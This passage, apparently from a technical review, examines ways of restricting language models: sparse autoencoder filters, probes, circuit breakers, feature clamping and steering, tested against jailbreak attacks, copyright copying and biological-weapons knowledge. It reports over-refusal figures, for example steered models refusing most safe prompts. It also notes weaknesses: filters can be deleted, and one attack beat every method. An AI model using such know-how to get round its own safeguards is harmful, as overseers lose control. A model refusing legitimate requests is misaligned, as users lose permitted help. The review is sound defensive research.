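$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,(m \odot z) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $m$ contains a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to drop, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If the autoencoder was trained only on in-scope text, every entry of $m$ can be 1. The later layers receive $h'$ and never the original, so they have to work without anything the decoder leaves out. They might still recompute some of it from what remains, as the astronomy model did after linear erasure.

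An autoencoder trained on banking text should rebuild activations from other subjects badly, because training reduced its errors only on banking. It has no direction for virology, so it has to approximate one with the directions it learned from banking text. The sparsity rule lets it use only a few dozen directions at a time, so it can rebuild well only activations that resemble those from its training text. Without the rule, it could rebuild almost any activation, because its thousands of directions together cover the whole activation space.

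*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) gives direct evidence that the training text matters. Its autoencoders, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using 195,000 clinical questions and answers, explained up to 20% more of the variance than autoencoders trained on broad text. A filter needs to reconstruct in-scope text well and all other text badly. The researchers wanted features that are easier to interpret, and their result supports only the first requirement. The second is less certain because banking and virology share grammar, numbers and the form of a question, and features for these will carry part of any request.

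O'Neill and colleagues also report higher loss recovery, a better guide than variance because it depends on the model's predictions. In its usual form it is

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{deleted}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{deleted}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss with the layer's activations deleted, rebuilt or left alone. A good filter would score close to 1 on in-scope text and close to 0 on everything else. Even a high score can hide real damage. If the three losses are 10, 2.4 and 2, the recovery is 95%, but perplexity has risen by half.

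### Five features, two of them in scope

Take a bank's assistant whose activations have three entries, and an autoencoder with five features. The bank keeps the first two.

| Feature | Direction | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | (1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Account balances | (0, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Virology | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | No |
| Poetry | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | No |
| Programming | (0, 0, −1) | No |

In this invented example, the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction and the activation, and a JumpReLU threshold sets every score below 3.5 to 0. The bias terms are 0.

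A customer asks whether a card payment has reduced her balance, and the activation is (5, 4, 0). The five scores are 5, 4, 3, 2.4 and 0, so only the first two features are active, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. A question about viruses produces the activation (3, 0, 4), with scores of 3, 0, 5, 3.2 and −4. Only the virology feature is active, and the filter drops it, so the later layers receive (0, 0, 0).

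The last two columns compare this filter with a linear projection onto the two kept directions.

| Request | Activation | Active features | After the SAE filter | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and balance | (5, 4, 0) | Payments, balances | (5, 4, 0) | (5, 4, 0) |
| Virology | (3, 0, 4) | Virology | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Payment and a Python script | (5, 0, −5) | Payments, programming | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
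| Virology, more strongly | (4.2, 0, 5.6) | Payments, virology, poetry | (4.2, 0, 0) | (4.2, 0, 0) |

The projection lets part of the virology question through because virology's direction overlaps with that of card payments. The autoencoder blocks that part because its card-payment score of 3 is below the threshold. But when the virology feature is stronger, the overlap lifts the score above the threshold, and the autoencoder lets through as much as the projection does.

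When a request combines a payment with a script, the filter removes the script and keeps the payment. A filter that halts the model would have to either stop the whole answer or allow all of it.

### How much protection it adds

Hernandez found that SAE filters made models safer than prompt engineering (writing instructions that limit the model to its job) or fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) did. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the small ones. Hernandez concludes that the filters can implement passive scoping but leave room for improvement.

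Most developers would try prompting and LoRA fine-tuning first, so the comparison is useful in practice. But it isn't a demanding test, because other researchers have found both methods easy to bypass. Stronger baselines would be probes and circuit breakers, the latter of which, like sparse autoencoder filters, change a model's internal representations.

A sparse autoencoder filter could make a model safer by suppressing features the model doesn't need for its purpose or by forcing activations through a sparse bottleneck. Saiyed and colleagues tested the second effect alone. They inserted ready-made autoencoders, trained on general text, into six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and kept every feature, so any gain in safety came from the bottleneck. They ran two automated attacks that had full access to the model and could adapt to the autoencoder. The median success rate fell from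 55% to 19% for one attack and from 19% to 10% for the other.

Attacks succeeded far less often when fewer features were active. In a further test on Gemma 2 9B, the researchers reused attacks prepared against the unedited model. The success rate was 21.2% with about 310 active features per token, 14.4% with 68, 3.2% with 36, and 0.9% with 11. A sparser code also preserves less of the original activation, so some harmful answers may have disappeared because the model had become worse at answering anything. The choice of layer involved a similar trade-off, and the middle layers best balanced resistance to attacks with ordinary performance.

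These results suggest that a scoped filter could resist some attacks even when its features are imperfectly chosen. They also show that a determined attacker still has a fair chance of succeeding against a bottleneck alone.

Switching features off may remove less than it seems to. When Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models, setting the relevant features to 0 was ineffective. A keep-list is much more drastic, because it drops every feature not on the list and the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But the knowledge may still remain if some of the kept features carry it.

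Running the filter adds little computation. In Gemma 2 9B, an encoder with 16,384 features takes about 117 million operations per token, around 0.6% of the model's own computation. But Delcourt and colleagues consider training an autoencoder just for scoping too expensive, though they suggest that an operator could reuse an existing one. Their view would rule out a dictionary made only from the bank's own text.

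### Six ways to refuse

A bank may not need to suppress any of a model's features if it can train the model to decline requests outside its scope. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024; final version published at AAAI, March 2026) compared six ways to make a model answer requests within its scope and refuse all others, but did not test SAE filters.

The simplest method is a system prompt that tells the model to answer only certain kinds of request. The other five methods use this prompt too. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer in-scope requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to others. Preference training pairs each request with both replies and teaches the model to prefer the answer for in-scope requests and the refusal for others. The probe averages the activations at each layer and passes the averages to a small network, which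 accepts or rejects the request. Of the six methods, only the probe works as a filter on an unchanged model.

Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to disrupt harmful answers, and Yunis and colleagues adapted it to out-of-scope ones. Let $r$ be the original model's activations at chosen layers and $r'$ the activations of the model in training. The loss has one part for in-scope requests and another for the rest:

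$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \lVert r - r'\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r, r')\big)$$

The first part of the loss keeps in-scope activations where they were. The second pushes out-of-scope activations until they are perpendicular to their original direction. If an out-of-scope activation was (3, 4) and becomes (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and this part of the loss is still high. At (4, −3), both are 0. The later layers then receive activations they can't use, and the model often repeats the same token. The researchers counted such output as a refusal, although the chatbot would seem broken to a customer.

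The sixth method applies fine-tuning, then circuit breakers. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B with two scopes. The language scope contains six kinds of task, including summarising and judging whether a review is positive. The mathematics scope contains word problems and working out what a described function returns. "New kinds" are out-of-scope requests unlike any in training.

| Method | Language: in-scope refused | Language: new kinds refused | Mathematics: in-scope refused | Mathematics: new kinds refused |
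|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

All the trained methods refused at least 95% of out-of-scope requests of the kinds included in their training. They differed on new kinds, which a default-deny rule also has to refuse. Fine-tuning did poorly on these, while circuit breakers and the probe did well.

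The probe also refused many legitimate requests. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope. At the rates in the language results, the probe would refuse about 45 of those 50 and about 180 of the 950 legitimate ones, so four in five refusals would be of legitimate requests. Circuit breakers refused exactly as many in-scope requests as the system prompt did, because their loss preserves how the model already handles such requests, including its mistakes.

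All the trained methods need examples of requests to refuse, but an autoencoder trained only on in-scope text does not. These examples need not cover every harm, and recipes, poems and quiz questions are easy to collect, which reduces the autoencoder's advantage. Fine-tuning improved as the researchers trained on more varied examples, and eventually gave the best results overall. Circuit breakers worked better when the examples had little variety. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, and the researchers could even limit a model to summarizing news, so that it refused other summaries.

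Yunis and colleagues also ran seven kinds of attack on the scoped models. The system prompt and fine-tuning resisted them poorly. Circuit breakers did better, both alone and after fine-tuning. The probe resisted attacks well but kept refusing legitimate requests. One attack defeated every method, though the answers it produced were mostly useless. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is close to perfect. Their most sophisticated attack used only ten requests per category and a small attacking model, so a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed more often.

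The models' activations may explain why fine-tuning is weak. Both fine-tuning and preference training changed the activations only near the end of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. A model that processes most of a request as it did before training gives an attacker more to exploit. But even circuit breakers changed the activations much less on new kinds of request.

Circuit breakers are also hard to set up. Their results varied widely with small changes in the number of training steps, and the best layers differed between models. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless examples of what to refuse are scarce.

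### Science questions only

Delcourt and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind on two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were in scope, and all other subjects, including the humanities and social sciences, were out of scope. The models could also choose a fifth answer, which counted as a refusal.

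Prompting failed again, either changing little or lowering accuracy on all subjects. The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model to make one part of it active only on STEM questions. This lowered its accuracy on STEM questions by less than 1%, but its accuracy on other subjects fell by only a little more than 5%.

Probes worked much better. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of every fifth block and used the most accurate one to decide whether the model should answer. The models' accuracy fell below 1% in the humanities and social sciences and to at most 5% in the remaining category, which includes medicine. STEM accuracy also fell, by 6.5% on the larger model and 18% on the smaller one, because the probe rejected some STEM questions.

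The post reports that the probes rejected more than 95% of out-of-scope questions, but that figure looks too high for the remaining category. The unedited models answered roughly 33% and 48% of questions correctly, so a score of 5% suggests that between a tenth and a seventh of the questions got through. All the questions were plain. The researchers had not yet tested requests written to get past the filter, or questions that span two subjects, such as how quantum uncertainty relates to divine omniscience.

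The scores were below 1% because the probe made the software refuse to answer, while the model's knowledge of history stayed intact. A model that knew nothing about history would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

### When a refusal is enough

A refusal is enough for the car dealer. Each off-topic Python script costs the dealer a little money and causes some embarrassment, so a method that stops 95% of them solves most of the problem. Visitors can also reach the model only through the dealer's software.

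A refusal is much weaker protection when one success does serious harm, because an attacker can keep trying. If the model can't do the task, further attempts don't help. Rauba and colleagues base their definition of privilege on this distinction between refusing and being unable. They define privilege as the set of computations a model can reach while it handles a request. Lowering privilege shrinks that set. A filter on the finished answer leaves it unchanged, so repeated sampling may still reach the harmful computation.

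An SAE filter falls between a refusal and a real loss of ability. The model's weights still contain the knowledge, but while the filter runs, the later layers can't use the features it drops. A low test score could come from the model refusing to answer or from the filter blocking the ability, so an operator would have to disable the refusals and check whether the model's answers are any better than guesses.

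Someone who has the model's weights can delete the filter. To protect against this, a developer has to keep the sensitive knowledge out of the main weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, an experimental way to do this that Anthropic developed with AE Studio. The developer adds a group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology neurons learn from it. The developer can later delete those neurons or leave them in place for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

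In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the ability about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, and the ability was about as hard to restore by further training. A method for removing the knowledge from a finished model did much worse, because a little retraining brought it back. Anthropic measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and has not used GRAM in any Claude model. GRAM also requires a list of sensitive subjects before training, so it lacks the main advantage of passive scoping, which needs no such list.

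### A model with no narrow purpose

All of these methods become less useful as the scope grows. In Yunis and colleagues' experiment, every trained method refused fewer new kinds of request with the six-task language scope than with the two-task mathematics scope. Part of the difference may be because the models with the wider scope had also been trained to refuse fewer kinds of request.

For a general assistant, the list of needed features would contain almost everything the model has learned, because its users include nurses, novelists, programmers and biology students. The operator could remove only the features that no legitimate user wants, which would mean writing a list of harms again. Some harmful abilities may not have their own features. Anthropic warns that dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

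One alternative is to choose a new scope for every request. Rauba and colleagues split this job between a monitor that gathers signals about the request, an allocator that decides how much of the model to make available, and an enforcer that applies the decision. For a nurse's question about drug doses, the system would enable the medical features and keep the programming features off. But the allocator has to identify what the request is about and whether this user should have the answer, so an attacker who can disguise a request from a classifier can also fool the allocator.

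The allocators that Rauba and colleagues tested had a different purpose. The ones that used the least capacity started with a small part of the model and made more available when the model was uncertain of its answer. This saves capacity on easy questions, but it would also make more of the model available for a hard question about making a weapon. For safety, the allocator would have to grant access according to who is asking and why, and it can't determine either from the model's uncertainty.

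## Switching off selected features during generation

An operator can suppress only the features linked to a known harm, instead of listing the features a model needs. In principle, everything else then keeps working.

### Finding the features behind copied text

Media organisations and authors have sued AI companies over models that may reproduce their work. A filter that compares a model's output with a blocklist of protected text can stop exact copies, but it misses paraphrases. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2026), in *SCOPE*, instead look inside the model for features that respond to copyrighted text. They use ready-made sparse autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and record the highest strength that each feature reaches in each text. The score of feature $i$ is

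$$Q(i) = P\big(z_i^{\text{copyrighted}} > z_i^{\text{general}}\big)$$

A feature's score is the chance that the feature is stronger in a random copyrighted text than in a random general one. SCOPE selects the 1,000 features with the highest scores.

The 2025 version of *SCOPE* describes the score $Q$ as approximately the feature's AUROC as a detector of copyrighted text. But AUROC counts a tie as half a success, while $Q$ counts it as a failure, and ties at 0 are common because most features are inactive in most texts. A feature that is active in 30% of copyrighted texts and never in general ones scores 0.3, while one that is active everywhere but stronger in the copyrighted text in 60% of comparisons scores 0.6. The ranking therefore favours common features over those specific to copyrighted text.

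Zhang, Hu and Wan report that the selected features correspond to things like character dialogue and plot transitions, which are just as common in out-of-copyright novels. SCOPE may therefore partly suppress a style of storytelling along with the memory of particular passages.

### Clamping a feature

Fixing a feature at a chosen value is called clamping. At each token, SCOPE sets a selected feature to 0 if its strength is above a threshold $\tau$. The software then rebuilds the activation and adds back the reconstruction error, the part of the original that the autoencoder failed to capture. The result is the same as subtracting the clamped features from the original activation:

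$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S,\; z_i > \tau} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Suppose the activation is (4, 6), the threshold is 4, and a selected feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 5. The software subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves (1, 2). If the strength were 3.9, the activation would not change.

SCOPE preserves its autoencoder's reconstruction error, unlike a filter that keeps only the features a task needs. Preserving the error protects ordinary answers but lets through any information about the protected text that the autoencoder did not capture.

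### How far copying fell

The researchers tested SCOPE on news articles and books from CoTaEval, a benchmark for copyright protection, and compared it with four other defences. One of these, MemFree, blocks any token that would complete a word sequence on a blocklist. Another, R-CAD, lowers the probability of tokens that the protected text makes more likely. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

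| Defence | Win rate on news | Win rate on books | Questions on protected news (F1) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 6.8% | 60.9 | 67.3% |
| Instruction not to copy | 25.3% | 28.0% | 60.2 | 67.0% |
| Random noise in the choice of tokens | 46.9% | 56.1% | 13.3 | 46.1% |
| MemFree | 64.5% | 49.0% | 55.9 | 66.1% |
| R-CAD | 64.1% | 63.3% | 58.5 | 66.3% |
| SCOPE | 71.7% | 70.9% | 59.4 | 66.7% |

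The win rate is the chance that a method's output resembles the original less than the output of another randomly chosen method does. By this measure, SCOPE reduced copying more often than its rivals did. But a publisher can't use the win rates to determine how much copied text remains, because they would stay the same if every method in the table copied half as much.

General quality fell slightly. Zhang, Hu and Wan describe MMLU accuracy as unchanged, although it fell by 0.6 percentage points on Gemma and 0.4 on Llama. The largest drop was in the score for Llama's summaries of books outside the blocklist, from 25.4 to 23.5. None of these tests involved writing original fiction, which suppressing dialogue and plot features would probably harm most.

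Clamping more features raised Llama's win rate on the books from 8.7% with none clamped to 68.5% with 1,000 and 72.5% with 2,000, but general performance began to decline beyond 1,000. In a reverse test, doubling the strength of the selected features lowered the win rate from 8.7% to 4.1%, which suggests that the features influence copying. The study did not test the filter against users trying to get past it.

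### Suppressing dangerous knowledge only when it comes up

SCOPE treats each token separately, whatever the rest of the text is about. Farrell, Lau and Conmy had clamped features for hazardous biology in a similar way, with substantial side effects on other abilities. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a check on the whole prompt. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first finds the features that are much stronger in research papers related to biological weapons than in ordinary Wikipedia text, and usually selects 10 to 20 of them. For each prompt, it then computes

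$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which a selected feature is active}}{\text{number of tokens in the prompt}}$$

If $\rho$ is above a threshold, the software sets all the selected features to a large negative number at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers set the threshold so that $\rho$ exceeds it for 5% of the Wikipedia texts. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a 20-token history question with one suspicious token ($\rho$ = 0.05) would not trigger the edit, but a 20-token question with 12 such tokens ($\rho$ = 0.6) would.

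The method was tested on Gemma 2 2B with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The WMDP-Bio and MMLU questions were limited to those that the unedited model answered correctly in every order of the options, so its score on both is 100% by design. RMU, the strongest earlier method, retrains the model's weights so that hazardous text produces random activations.

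| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Farrell, Lau and Conmy's clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

Guessing would score 25%. If the model guesses whenever a method blocks its knowledge, a score of 29.6% means it could still answer about 6% of the questions without guessing, compared with a third under RMU.

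However, the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they don't measure how the filter affects ordinary biology questions. In a further experiment, Muhamed and colleagues selected 20 features just by searching published feature descriptions for "Biology", and the filter using those features also beat RMU. A filter that blocked all biology could therefore do very well on this benchmark and still be useless to a medical student.

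The researchers also ran a harder test, in which the unwanted and the useful text were closely related. They trained Gemma on the Harry Potter books and tried to suppress what it had learned from them while preserving what it knew from a fan encyclopedia. The score on questions about the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and the score on the encyclopedia didn't fall. Word-for-word copying of the books fell much less, by 45%, from 15.8 to 8.7.

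Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tested two other conditional rules on the same size of model. The stronger rule set a single feature associated with refusals to −500 whenever a dangerous-biology feature became active. It lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2% on WMDP-Bio and from 57.1% to 53.5% on MMLU. RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 31.5% with no loss on MMLU. The −500 setting would seem to push the model away from refusing, but in a small adversarial test the model produced gibberish, so the edit probably works by breaking the computation. This stops the dangerous answer, but anyone whose harmless question triggers the edit also gets gibberish.

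The adversarial test used one question. RMU also withstood the attack, and Khoriaty and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack was too weak.

Someone with a model's weights could delete the filter, but customers who fine-tune the model through a company's servers can't. Muhamed and colleagues simulated such customers by training the model directly on the WMDP-Bio questions. RMU alone soon stopped protecting the model, and the guardrail alone gradually lost its effect, but a model with both scored close to chance through all ten rounds of training.

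### Halving the toxic part of an activation

A sparse autoencoder isn't the only way to find features to suppress. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, use gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would change the model's output. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, then removed one token at a time to see which tokens made the continuation toxic. For each toxic token, they computed the direction in which the final layer's activation would have to move to make that token more likely. The main directions among these form the columns of a matrix $V$, and the filter weakens them:

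$$h' = h - \beta\, VV^{\top}h$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, which the researchers chose for Mistral-7B, this halves the part of the activation that lies in the toxic subspace.

Because the edit is at the last layer, it probably works much like a soft blocklist of words. The model gets a token's logit by taking the dot product of $h$ with a vector for that token, $w_y$. If we ignore the normalisation that many models apply just before this step, the gradient for a toxic token $y$ is

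$$g = w_y - \sum_v p_v w_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. This is the toxic token's own vector minus the average over all tokens, so the filter mostly removes directions that make particular words more likely. The published examples fit this explanation. In one of them, the model completes "full of" with "it" instead of a swear word.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
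|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 39.3% | 25.9% | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9% | 36.2% | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3% | 53.9% | 30.0 | 30.2 |

Toxicity fell by 29% to 38% on the three larger models and hardly at all on the smallest. Singh and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't increase perplexity, but in their own results it rose by 15% to 36% on the larger models. The average score on seven question-answering and reasoning tests barely changed. A model's writing can get worse without lowering its scores on such tests, so an operator should measure both.

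Applying the edit only where a classifier predicted toxicity reduced Mistral-7B's toxicity further, to 28.6%, and raised perplexity only to 8.6. Applying edits conditionally also helped with dangerous knowledge.

### What one feature can cost

Concern about side effects goes back at least to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024). In this study, researchers at Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI strengthened a feature instead of suppressing one. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, how to make a Molotov cocktail, and looked for features that were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers tested candidates from this group, chose the one that increased refusals most consistently, and clamped it to a high value on every token of every conversation.

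| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The extra refusals of safe prompts are unsurprising. The loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on those tests. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often.

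To check whether safety features cause the damage, the researchers strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead. Performance fell by as much or more, and the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to be active where it doesn't belong, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, with refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

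A plain instruction to consider safety before answering protected against the multi-turn attacks better than steering did. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 29.4% and lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point, but it raised the refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts to only 69.5%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when necessary, for example when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt. The guardrails for biology and the gated toxicity filter follow this idea and had much smaller side effects. Both methods also suppress features that are already active in harmful text, whereas the 2024 study forced a feature to be active everywhere. Another approach is to avoid editing features that cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies whether statistics about a feature can predict these effects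 before anyone edits it.

### An edit that vanishes on harmless prompts

*AlphaSteer* (2025) builds the condition into the edit itself. Instead of adding the same refusal vector $r$ to every activation, it multiplies each activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \Delta h, \qquad \Delta h_{\text{harmless}} \approx 0, \quad \Delta h_{\text{harmful}} \approx r$$

The null space of a set of activations consists of the directions in which they have no component. Training makes $\Delta$ respond only to directions in which harmless activations have almost no component, so these activations pass through almost unchanged.

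Suppose harmless activations have three entries and the third is always 0. The matrix can add $r$ multiplied by the third entry, regardless of the first two. The harmless activation (5, 2, 0) then doesn't change, while the harmful activation (5, 2, 1) gets the full refusal vector and (5, 2, 0.1) gets a tenth of it.

*AlphaSteer* reports that its method induced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across a wide range of jailbreaks. Activations for harmless prompts generally stayed in place even when the researchers steered more strongly, which is when an unconditional refusal vector does the most harm.

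The constraint has the same weaknesses as an anomaly detector fitted to normal activations. It has no effect when a harmful activation lies entirely in the directions that harmless prompts use, and it may push the model towards refusing a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared AlphaSteer with its own method, which computes a single number for each token that sets how strongly to steer. AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off between steering effect and MMLU accuracy on all three models, especially Qwen 2.5 7B. This is weaker evidence than an independent test, because the developers of the rival method ran the comparison with their own version of AlphaSteer.

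### Detecting an error without correcting it

Suppressing a feature stops a behaviour only if the model uses that feature to produce it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They put 500 trivia questions to each of seven models, which had between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. They then took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activation just before it began to answer.

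The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. The steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models, at any of six strengths. The models' own confidence in their answers predicted errors better than the probes did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the detailed results show 0.101.)

The experiment is less decisive than its result suggests, because the probes were weak and the researchers edited only one layer at one position. Steering also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and the smallest models got about nine in ten questions wrong. A fairer test for a safety filter would be whether steering makes the model admit that it doesn't know. It is also odd that steering corrected none of the wrong answers. The researchers made more than 14,000 attempts on the seven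 models' more than 2,400 wrong answers, and even random changes would normally correct a few. The edit may have been too slight to change many answers.

Other studies have found the same gap between detection and control under different conditions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that clamping sparse autoencoder features and other methods failed to correct a model's errors, even though the model's activations represented the relevant information almost perfectly. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best controls it. For the format of an answer, the angle was close to 0°, so one direction could be used for both. For hallucination, it was about 83°, so only about 12% of a push along the detecting direction goes along the controlling one. The angle describes the gap but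 didn't predict which behaviours could be steered.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a statistical reason. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations of two groups, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group. The best linear probe under standard assumptions is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

which generally points in a different direction from $\Delta\mu$. Suppose one entry of an activation records toxicity plus the length of the message, and a second entry records only the length. A good probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel out the length, so its direction is (1, −1). Toxic and harmless messages differ only in the first entry, so $\Delta\mu$ is (1, 0). Editing along the probe's direction would also change the model's record of the length, which has nothing to do with toxicity.

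The same distinction applies inside a sparse autoencoder. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a set of probes without labels and the decoder's directions as the features to edit. But using the difference in averages, $\Delta\mu$, doesn't guarantee control either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used this method, as Roy and colleagues did. The paper tried to steer which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The $\Delta\mu$ direction separated the cases best but steered poorly, and it introduced refusals and repetition. Averaging four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, worked better.

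Being able to read a feature therefore doesn't mean that editing it will change what the model does. An operator has to test the edited model's answers and read some of them. In one setting of the instruction experiment, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, but an automatic checker still counted some as successes. A filter that halts the answer only needs its probe to detect harmful answers, which the probe can do even if its direction plays no part in producing them.
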